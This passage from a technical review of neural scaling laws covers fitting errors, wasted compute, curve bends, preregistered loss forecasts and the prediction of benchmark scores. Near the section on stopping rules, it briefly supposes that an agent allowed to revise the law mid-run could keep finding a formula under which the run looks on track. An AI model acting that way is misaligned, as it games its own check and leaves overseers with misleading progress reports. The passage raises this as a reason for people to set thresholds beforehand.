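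| Loss at 10^24 FLOPs | 1.90 | 1.96 |

The recommended sizes differ by about a quarter at the pilot budget, and the losses by only 0.01, but at 1,000 times the compute one recommended model is almost twice the size of the other. The refitted constants agree with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, and with their two other methods.

The original fit went wrong because the program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the optimiser stop too early. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. The same fault made the paper's confidence interval for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, far too narrow. By the replication's estimate, an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The replication's own 80% interval is about 0.05 wide. Over a factor of 1,000 in compute, that uncertainty alone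 changes the estimated best model size by nearly 20% in either direction.

### Why a wrong size may cost little

Near the best size, a small change in N raises one penalty by almost exactly as much as it lowers the other. The next table assumes that the refitted constants are right and the budget is 10^24 FLOPs. Wasted compute is the share of the budget that the developer could have saved by training a model of the best size to the same loss.

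| Size chosen | Extra loss | Wasted compute |
|---|---|---|
| 52 billion (from the original constants) | 0.003 | 12% |
| Half or twice the best size | 0.004 | 16% |
| A quarter or four times the best size | 0.018 | 48% |

A loss difference of 0.003 would be hard to notice, but 12% of a large budget is a lot of money. The developer can reduce the risk by choosing a size between the two recommendations. Training a model with about 70 billion parameters wastes only about 3% of the compute, whichever set of constants is right.

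The calculation covers only training. After training, a model twice the size takes about twice the compute for every token it processes, so the smaller one is usually the better choice when a developer is unsure. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of small and medium-sized production models often deliberately train on more data than the optimum. The formula for N* therefore matters most for the largest models.

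Errors in the predicted loss are less forgiving. The two sets of constants differ by 0.06 in the loss they predict at 10^24 FLOPs, about 3%. If the refitted constants are right, reaching the 1.90 that the original constants promise would take about 21 times more compute. The same law gives a rough conversion for other errors:

| Error in the predicted loss | Extra compute needed to make up for it |
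|---|---|
| 0.2% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 49% |
| 1% | 2.3 times the budget |
| 2.68% | 13 times the budget |

The last figure is the 2022 form's average error on Farseer's target runs. The conversion also helps explain why the nearly equally good fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei compared could disagree so widely about the compute needed for a given loss. Where the curve is almost flat, a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute.

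### Errors from the fitting method

Many laboratories use Hoffmann and colleagues' second method instead of fitting the full formula. They train models of several sizes at each of a few compute budgets. For each budget, they fit a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size and take its lowest point as the best size. They then fit a power law relating the best size to the compute budget.

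Czech and colleagues show that fitting a parabola gives biased answers even with noiseless data. The true curve is only approximately a parabola. When α and β differ, the curve is lopsided, so the fitted parabola's lowest point lies slightly to one side of the true optimum. With the original constants and sizes from 1/16 to 16 times the best one, the method recommends 5% too few tokens at 10^24 FLOPs. When one exponent is three times the other, the shortfall is 23%.

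A second bias arises when the tested sizes are not centred on the optimum, which nobody knows beforehand. If they drift further off centre as the budget grows, the exponent itself is wrong, and the error grows the further the law is extrapolated.

One study read the pilot results for Llama 3 off a published chart and fitted them with both parabolas and the full formula. At the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs of the largest Llama 3 model, the parabolas recommended about 60% more tokens than the full formula. That allocation would waste an estimated 6.5% of the compute, worth $1.4 million (90% interval: $0.4 million to $2.9 million). The two methods almost agreed once the off-centre and nearly flat curves were removed. The estimate of waste assumes that the full formula is correct, and would change if it isn't.

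Their remedy makes the full formula easier to fit. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of those three directly. The program then searches over only two constants instead of five. In noiseless tests, this method recovered all five constants almost exactly. An agent can write the program in a few lines, and the method avoids much of the trouble with starting points.

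### Errors from the choice of runs

The choice of pilot runs can also bias the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer fitted the 2022 form to only their runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 10^22 FLOPs the recommended ratio was below 18. When they used only the runs with at least 22 tokens per parameter, it was above 22. Excluding all models above about 100 million parameters also changed the ratio considerably.

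*Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of such comparisons. The team trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each and saved more than 4,000 checkpoints. They then fitted the size exponent both from the lowest losses at each level of compute and from the full 2022 formula. The growth columns show how much larger the best model becomes with 1,000 times the compute.

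| Checkpoints used | Exponent, lowest losses | Growth | Exponent, full formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.458 | 24× | 0.697 | 123× |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 31× | 0.699 | 125× |
| Above 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 249× | 0.752 | 180× |
| Half the learning rate | 0.513 | 35× | 0.674 | 105× |
| With a cooldown | 0.597 | 62× | 0.699 | 125× |

The recommended growth ranges from 24 to 249 times, although all the models come from one family and one laboratory. The third row is the most extreme because its fit has no data near 20 tokens per parameter. No model is much larger than 2 billion parameters, so every checkpoint above 120 billion tokens has roughly 60 or more tokens per parameter.

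The last two rows concern the training recipe. A cooldown lowers the learning rate to zero over a final stretch of training, here an extra 10% of the tokens. Both sets stop at about 100 billion tokens, so the second row is the best comparison. Relative to that row, halving the learning rate hardly changes the exponent from the lowest losses, while the cooldown raises it from 0.50 to 0.60. Someone who fits a law to checkpoints without a cooldown but uses a cooldown in the target run may therefore choose the wrong size.

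The full formula was less sensitive to these choices than the lowest losses were, but it may still be wrong, because its exponents are all well above the 0.51 from the replication.

Using the same learning rate for every model size is another source of error. In the models that Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer trained, the best rate was 0.004 for 12 million parameters and 0.001 for 1 billion. Fixing one rate for all sizes greatly changed the fitted law. Surprisingly, a fit to the runs at every learning rate, including the poor ones, was close to the carefully tuned fit.

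The error also depends on the gap in scale between the pilot runs and the target. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the 2022 form to the replication's reconstructed data. The curve matched even the largest runs when they fitted it to all of them, but its predictions were clearly worse when they fitted it to the small runs and tested it on runs with 50 times the compute. The predictions got worse still as the gap grew.

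Li, Zheng and colleagues tested how the error of their Farseer law changes with the size of the pilot runs. When the largest pilot model had 1.9 billion parameters, the law's error on 6.4-billion-parameter models was 0.60%. When the largest had 5.4 billion, the error fell to 0.06%. Most of that improvement comes from extrapolating to models only 1.2 times the size of the largest pilot, rather than more than three times, so the 0.06% error is weak evidence about long extrapolations.

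### Changes between the pilot runs and the target

A law describes one recipe, and developers often change the recipe before the target run. Changing the data is especially risky. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) examined laws that predict a model's loss on one body of text from its loss on another. Changing the training data changed these laws substantially, while changing the architecture or tokenizer had only minor effects. These laws don't describe how either loss changes with scale, so a different architecture could still change how fast the loss falls with compute.

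A law's functional form may still hold when the training data changes, even if its constants have to be refitted. Li, Zheng and colleagues refitted Farseer to models trained on a mixture of English and Chinese, and it predicted the results of held-out 3.2-billion-parameter models to within 0.08%. But the refit required new pilot runs on that mixture.

The law's form also affects how much data it recommends. According to Farseer, the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute, and the usual 20 is right only at around 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPs. Under the replication's constants, the ratio falls slightly instead. Li, Zheng and colleagues note that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 use more tokens per parameter, as Farseer recommends. This is weak support, because developers also have a commercial reason to train smaller models for longer.

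### Bends in the curve

Real scaling curves do not always follow a single power law. In 2022 Caballero, Gupta, Rish and Krueger proposed the broken neural scaling law, a formula that joins several power-law segments with smooth bends. It can describe a bend only if the pilot runs have reached it.

Even a mild bend in the law can double the compute needed to reach a given loss. Suppose that in the earlier high-floor law, 2 + x^(−0.5), where x is compute relative to the smallest run, the exponent halves to 0.25 beyond x = 256. The loss at x = 1,024 would then be 2.04 instead of 2.03. Under the original law, the loss would have reached 2.04 at x = 512.

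Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found a real bend. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. In Craftax, a game of exploration and combat that was one of their two environments, the larger of two models was ahead at 10^14 FLOPs, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. They suspect that at the middle budget the programs were switching from fighting to entering a dungeon, which earns more reward. Replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from seeing more data for the same compute.

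A planner whose pilot runs all fell between 10^14 and 3 × 10^14 FLOPs would have concluded that smaller models scale better. Because of this reversal, the team left the 10^14 runs in Craftax out of its fit for batch size and learning rate. That choice is reasonable, but the team could make it only because it had larger runs for comparison.

### Predictions checked against larger runs

The same study fitted its laws for model size and performance to compute budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOPs, then tested them on training runs at 10 and 100 times the largest budget. It measured performance by Elo, a rating from chess. Two trained programs attempt the same game levels, and the one with the higher score wins the match.

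The table lists these results alongside two from language models. Delphi is a series of models from Marin, the project behind the 32-billion-parameter model discussed earlier. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the team registered its forecast before the largest run, which used 10^23 FLOPs to train a 25-billion-parameter model.

| Prediction | Scale-up | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi, final loss | 300× compute | Within 0.2% |
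| Farseer, 25.1-billion-parameter model | More than 10× | 0.47% |
| Best model size, Starpilot (a shooting game) | 10× compute | 31% too large |
| Best model size, Craftax | 10× compute | 3% too large |
| Elo, Starpilot | 10× compute | 41 points too high |
| Elo, Craftax | 10× compute | 45 points too low |
| Elo, Starpilot | 100× compute | 80 points too high |
| Elo, Craftax | 100× compute | 81 points too high |

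The Starpilot result is an example of a flat optimum. The recommended model was 31% too large, but its chance of beating the best one was only about one percentage point below 50%. In Craftax, the recommended size was almost exactly right, but the recommended model did slightly worse, with a chance 3.6 points below 50%. With results this noisy, the measured best size is also uncertain.

The Elo errors roughly doubled between 10 and 100 times the compute, and at 100 times both forecasts were too high. The laws predict that ten times more compute adds 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so a shortfall of 80 points means the runs performed as the laws would predict for a little under half their compute. The team did not search for the best settings at that scale, so part of the shortfall may come from the recommended size, batch size or learning rate.

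Predicting the average reward directly worked much worse. In Craftax, a straight line did not even fit the pilot results. A planner should therefore check that the measured quantity changes smoothly before extrapolating it.

Delphi is the most impressive result in the table because its 0.2% error in the loss corresponds to less than a fifth of the compute on the conversion above, and nobody could have adjusted the law after seeing the outcome. Marin has preregistered forecasts more than once. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a forecast of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token. The run ended with a lower loss, which is better for the model but still an error in the law's forecast.

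Two forecasts from one careful project cannot show how accurate such forecasts usually are. Laboratories also have more reason to publish a success than a failure, unless they announced the forecast beforehand.

Li and Maddison report the longest extrapolation, up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs. Their law treats training as a noisy descent into a valley that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. It takes the batch size and the number of updates as separate inputs, whereas the 2022 form uses only their product, the number of tokens, and it predicted the larger runs better than the 2022 form did. But all of these runs used at most 6 × 10^19 FLOPs, less than a thousandth of the compute in Delphi's largest run. The error could be larger or smaller when a law is extrapolated by the same factor to a frontier run.

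### What a planner can do

An agent can catch some mistakes before any training. The design test by Kricheli and colleagues needs only the planned numbers of tokens per parameter, k, and a rough value for β. A plan passes if the variance of k^(−β) over the planned ratios exceeds a threshold of (1 + the average of k^(−2β))²/100. With β = 0.28, the variance is only 84% of the threshold for a plan with ratios of 20 and 200, but nearly three times the threshold for one with ratios of 5 and 200. Passing does not guarantee accurate constants, and most of the published designs that failed did so by a modest margin. However, the calculation takes an agent seconds, and the result can change which runs the developer pays for.

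The planner needs a range for the target loss as well as a single figure. One way to estimate it is the bootstrap, which randomly resamples the pilot runs with repeats allowed, refits the law and records the new prediction each time. *Chinchilla Scaling* did this 4,000 times. An agent can run the whole procedure, but it has to check that every refit converges. The intervals in the original 2022 Chinchilla paper were too narrow because the refits had stopped early.

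A bootstrap interval assumes that the functional form is right. To see what happens if it is not, the agent can fit rival forms to the same runs and compare them at the target. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) did this with 117 models trained on program code. The 2022 form had an average error of 1.03% and Farseer 0.82%, which is hardly a decisive difference. The published constants give these predictions:

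| Parameters | Tokens | 2022 form | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.247 | 0.227 |
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 0.232 | 0.173 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.219 | 0 |

The two laws' predictions differ by about 1% in the first row, but in the third row Farseer's is 25% lower. A developer who had fitted only one law would not have known how much the forecast depended on the choice of form. When rival laws predict different losses, it is worth checking whether they also lead to different decisions. They may imply similar model sizes, or a compromise may be available, like the 70-billion-parameter model above.

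If the decision depends on which law is right, the planner can train a model at an intermediate scale. With pilot runs at 10^21 FLOPs and a target at 10^24, a run halfway between them on a logarithmic scale takes 3.2 × 10^22 FLOPs, or about 3% of the target's compute. The original and refitted constants of the 2022 law predict best losses of 2.05 and 2.08 at that scale, whereas their predictions differ by only 0.01 at the pilot scale. The run should use the target's data, schedule and architecture, so that it also tests whether the law still holds when these differ from the pilot runs. The agent can calculate where the rival laws' predictions differ most relative to the compute required, as SL² does, and should record each law's prediction before the run starts.

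The Elo errors above grew with extrapolation distance, so an error measured in this test at 30 times the pilot compute is better treated as a minimum for the error at 1,000 times than as an estimate of it.

The last safeguard is a stopping rule for the target run. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page on forecasts within a run, fits a curve to the validation losses from the first part of a run and extrapolates it to the end. It then measures the average and worst error over completed runs. A planner could build the rule by calibrating this method on the pilot runs and agreeing before launch to pause the target run if the forecast leaves the expected range. The pilot runs need the same learning-rate schedule as the target run.

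A language model can also make this forecast. In a worked example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 received the configuration and the first 20% of a small mixture-of-experts run and had to predict the final loss. It stated its assumptions, including that the run would not diverge or restart and that the data mixture would stay the same. An agent watching a real run could check these conditions continuously and raise an alarm when one no longer holds.

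People still have to set the threshold, since it depends on how much a delay and a slightly worse model would each matter. They should set it before the run begins. Otherwise, an agent that may revise the law during training could keep finding a formula under which the run is on track.

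## Do predictions of loss carry over to what a model can do?

Developers want models that can do tasks such as solving maths problems or writing code, and loss measures these abilities only indirectly. They would rather predict downstream scores, which are results on tests of such tasks. Safety teams would too, because a good forecast could help them anticipate the scale at which a dangerous ability appears.

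An accurate forecast of loss does not guarantee an accurate forecast of a benchmark score. Marin predicted the final loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2%. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard law to the smaller Delphi models' scores on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. The law's forecast for the largest model was 13 percentage points below its actual score of 25.9%. Raising the compute limit on these pilot runs from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points.

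### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Loss usually falls a little with every increase in scale, but a benchmark score can stay flat over a wide range of scales. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, and small models may do no better. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out the answer, all the Delphi models below 10^22 FLOPs score between 0.5% and 2%, which leaves almost no trend to extrapolate.

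Part of the reason is that most tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model has an independent 0.8 chance of getting each one right. It will solve 11% of such problems. At 0.9 it solves 35%, and at 0.95 it solves 60%. The score then levels off as it approaches 100%, or earlier if the answer key contains mistakes.

Small tests give noisy scores. Van Adrichem and colleagues used 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A model that can solve 12% of such problems will typically score about four points higher or lower on any particular set of 60. Developers can measure loss on hundreds of thousands of tokens, so their loss measurements have much less of this noise.

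Scores also depend heavily on the training data. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compares one series of models trained on web text, code and mathematics with another trained only on C4, a collection of web pages. The C4 models did no better than chance on code and maths tests, although their scores on eight other tests rose with compute as expected. Training after the main run, for example to follow instructions, can also change scores.

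### Fitting the score directly

The simplest method ignores loss and fits the score to compute. Krajewski and colleagues use this formula:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each test. The formula can describe a score that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off towards 100%. For example, if accuracy is 20% at 10^21 FLOPs and 40% at 10^22, the formula predicts 59% at 10^23 and 74% at 10^24. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0:

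Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

The formula, fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, predicted scores on twelve tests for models with up to 6.7 times that compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. That is accurate enough for many decisions, but the extrapolation is short. All the models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The fits also left out every run that scored less than five points above chance, so a developer whose pilot models all score near chance would have no data to fit.

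### Going through the loss

The two-step method first predicts the loss and then converts it into a score. The usual conversion is an S-shaped logistic curve:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the difference between that score and the curve's maximum, L₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and k sets its steepness. In some versions, L is the loss on the test's correct answers instead of on general text.

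Suppose a test has b = 0, a = 1, L₀ = 2.0 and k = 25. The losses in the table come from the 2022 law with refitted constants, using the best model size at each level of compute.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy if the loss is 0.02 higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.31 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 10^23 | 2.03 | 32.1 | 22.3 |
| 10^24 | 1.96 | 73.1 | 62.2 |
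| 10^26 | 1.88 | 95.3 | 92.4 |

An error of 0.02 in predicted loss is about 1% of the loss, but it shifts accuracy by 10 or 11 points on the steep part of the curve and by three points or less elsewhere. With its original constants, the 2022 law predicts a loss of 1.90 at 10^24 FLOPs, which would mean an accuracy of 92% instead of 73%.

The position of the curve is another source of error. If the midpoint were at a loss of 1.9, a model trained with 10^21 FLOPs would still solve almost nothing, but accuracy at 10^24 FLOPs would be 18% instead of 73%, even with a perfect forecast of the loss.

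Errors in real loss forecasts are large enough to affect predictions of accuracy. *Meta Models* (2026) used a general-purpose prediction model for tables to forecast Delphi's losses based on runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. The error was 0.005 at 10^21 FLOPs and 0.032 at 10^23. The loss forecast at 10^23 is still good, but an error of 0.032 would shift the predicted accuracy by almost 20 points on the steepest part of the curve above.

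Van Adrichem and colleagues tried the two-step method on Delphi and GSM8K, using the loss on worked solutions. When they fitted both steps to the smallest models, the forecast stayed near zero and missed the largest model's accuracy by 16 to 24 points. They then fitted the second step to eleven models from outside the series, some of them stronger than the target. This gave a good S-curve, but errors in the first step still made the accuracy forecasts poor. A developer training the most capable model yet would have no stronger models to use in the second step.

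Krajewski and colleagues compared both methods on their own runs. The broken power law in the table is the broken neural scaling law mentioned earlier, with one bend.

| Method | Average relative error on larger runs (%) | Average absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Direct, broken power law | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to score | 6.7 | 4.4 |
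| Two steps, logistic curve | 6.4 | 4.7 |

The direct power law has a reported relative error of 4.7% over all twelve tests, so this comparison probably covers only some of them. Even so, the direct method looks like the better default when the pilot models already score above chance.

### Using models that already exist

A third method needs no pilot runs. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected the scores of about 5,000 existing models and tested some 2,000 more. For each test they fitted an S-curve in the logarithm of pretraining compute:

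q(C) = y₀ + h / (1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

They placed the curve so that about 98% of models with a given amount of compute score below it. It therefore estimates what a very good developer could achieve after all later training, not what a typical model will score. At 10^24 FLOPs, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a maths benchmark.

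Zhang and colleagues checked whether such curves go out of date by fitting them to models from one period and comparing them with the next period's releases. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On MATH, more new models scored above the curve than expected, because developers kept getting better results from the same compute.

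This check covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so it shows how well the curves hold up over time, not how well they extrapolate to larger models. It is also fairly easy, because even a constant that ignored compute missed the intended 98% by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

The data also show how much later training matters. Models that have had only their main training score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but far below it on MATH and IFEval. A law fitted only to such models could predict a finished model's knowledge fairly well but badly underestimate its maths ability.

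### How many tasks scale regularly?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) make the best-known case against all these predictions in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly along the expected line on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy, or showed no trend.

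They also found that small changes in the setup could change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, which of two training datasets looked better depended on the text used to measure loss. Performance on CommonsenseQA scaled cleanly in one study but rose and fell in another that used fewer answer options. Performance on BoolQ seemed to show no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but the trend appeared in a study with a wider range.

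Some of the 61% of tasks outside the 39% figure may still be predictable. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as regular only if its score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They classed tasks with a sudden, S-shaped rise as irregular because such curves are hard to extrapolate, but a logistic law can describe these tasks once some pilot models are past the plateau. Lourie and colleagues also say that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties.

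Fixing the training data also helps. Loss then corresponds to ability even across changes in architecture, size and tokenizer, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research with small models. Krajewski and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because each of their laws covers one data mixture and one training recipe. They also chose popular tests and left out runs that scored near chance. Their results and the 39% figure can both be right, since a planner can control the recipe but often can't choose a test that scales well.

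In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), who include all three people who wrote the 2025 critique, instead argue that no single formula can cover so many kinds of curve. They trained a small neural network on the score histories of 144 training runs. The network takes a new run's scores for the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic laws, even though the logistic laws were given the true future loss.

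However, the logistic laws did not use the run's early scores. A version of the network given those scores but no losses also beat the logistic laws on nine of the ten main tests, so much of the improvement probably comes from the early scores. The logistic laws' error was about four times as high on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models. That is a weakness, but the network can help a planner only after the target run has begun.

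Someone choosing between two recipes only needs to know which is better. Hu and colleagues' network picked the better of two configurations 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the logistic laws. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) also tests how well laws fitted to smaller models rank 1-billion-parameter models, and reports that its method gave more reliable results than others on four question-answering benchmarks.

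### Making the test easier for small models

Van Adrichem and colleagues address the plateau by giving each model part of a worked solution, without the final answer. They vary the amount, called the hint level H, from nothing to the whole solution. In another version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences which token the tested model writes next. With enough help, even small models solve some problems, and their accuracy rises smoothly with H.

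They then fit one law to all the models and hint levels together:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))))

C is the logarithm of compute, F is a minimum score, and L and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve. Setting H to 0 gives the forecast for the original test. The law assumes that a given amount of help is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor for every model, which was roughly true in their data.

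For the forecasts to work, the benefit of a hint has to depend on the model's ability to use it. As a control, the team replaced the model's answer with the correct one in a share H of cases. All models that originally scored zero then had identical results at every hint level, and the forecasts were useless.

On Delphi, the version with the stronger model predicted the GSM8K accuracy of the 10^23-FLOP model to within three points, using only models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs. Across Delphi and four other model families, on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions), hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The standard law's worst failure was on the Qwen2.5 family, where it used the two smallest models to predict that the largest would score almost 100% on AIME. The largest model scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by three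 points.

These are the most encouraging results so far for predicting a score from models that nearly always fail. But the main comparison left out families whose models all scored above zero, which would have given the standard law more usable data. The method also needs a correct worked solution for every problem, and the results are sensitive to noise. With one training run per compute level instead of up to three, the mean error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

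### What an agent's law could repair

Judging by their names, 18 of the 30 tasks in SLDBench v2 have downstream targets. They are the 12 ColPret tasks, four of the five tasks on image models, a comparison of language-model training data, and a set of Portuguese tests for models that turn text into lists of numbers. The other 12 concern losses. Meng and colleagues do not report the agents' scores by task or by type of target, so we can't yet tell from their results whether agents predict losses better than downstream scores.

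The published totals set a lower limit on the share of downstream-task runs with an R² above 0.5. In the passive setting, 72.2% of all 720 runs exceeded 0.5. Even if every loss-task run did, at least 54% of the downstream-task runs must have as well. The same calculation gives at least two thirds for Claude Opus 5.5. In the active setting, the limit is only 11%, which is too low to be informative.

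Some of the agents' advantage over the reference law may come from the shape of downstream curves. Each term of the reference law either keeps getting steeper or keeps levelling off when plotted against the logarithm of scale. So with a single feature, the law cannot describe a score that is flat, then rises, then levels off. An agent can write a logistic curve with a floor at chance and a ceiling below 100%, and can let related tests share a constant.

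A more flexible curve does not always predict scores better either. In Krajewski and colleagues' comparison on twelve tests, the broken power law was more accurate on six and the simpler power law on the other six, but the broken law's average error was higher (2.5 points against 2.0). Zhang and colleagues also found that a more flexible curve predicted new models' scores no better than the plain S-curve.

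No formula can recover information that the pilot results don't contain. In the earlier example, the curves with midpoints at 2.0 and 1.9 both predict almost zero for every pilot model up to 10^21 FLOPs, so an agent could only guess whether the result at the target would be 73% or 18%. A law also can't predict the effect of later training if none of the pilot models had any.

Noise also limits the achievable R². Suppose the target models' true accuracies average around 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the test has 100 questions. Random variation in the number of correct answers adds noise to the measured accuracies, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Even a law that predicted every model's true accuracy perfectly would have an R² of about 0.54.

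An agent can use background knowledge to forecast better than it could from the numbers alone. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* compared language models with curve-fitting programs at predicting the rest of a training run from its first 20%. It scored skill on a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is a perfect forecast. On losses, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve fitter 0.62. On reinforcement learning rewards, which are noisy and closer to a downstream score, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13. About a third of the language model's advantage on rewards came from reading the experiment's description and code.

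When all the pilot models are near chance, an agent could help most by collecting different measurements. It could test each model several times, train with more random seeds, record the loss on correct answers, or write worked solutions and use them as hints. Language models already wrote the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam solutions for van Adrichem and colleagues. The agents in SLDBench v2 had only recorded results, so they could do none of this.
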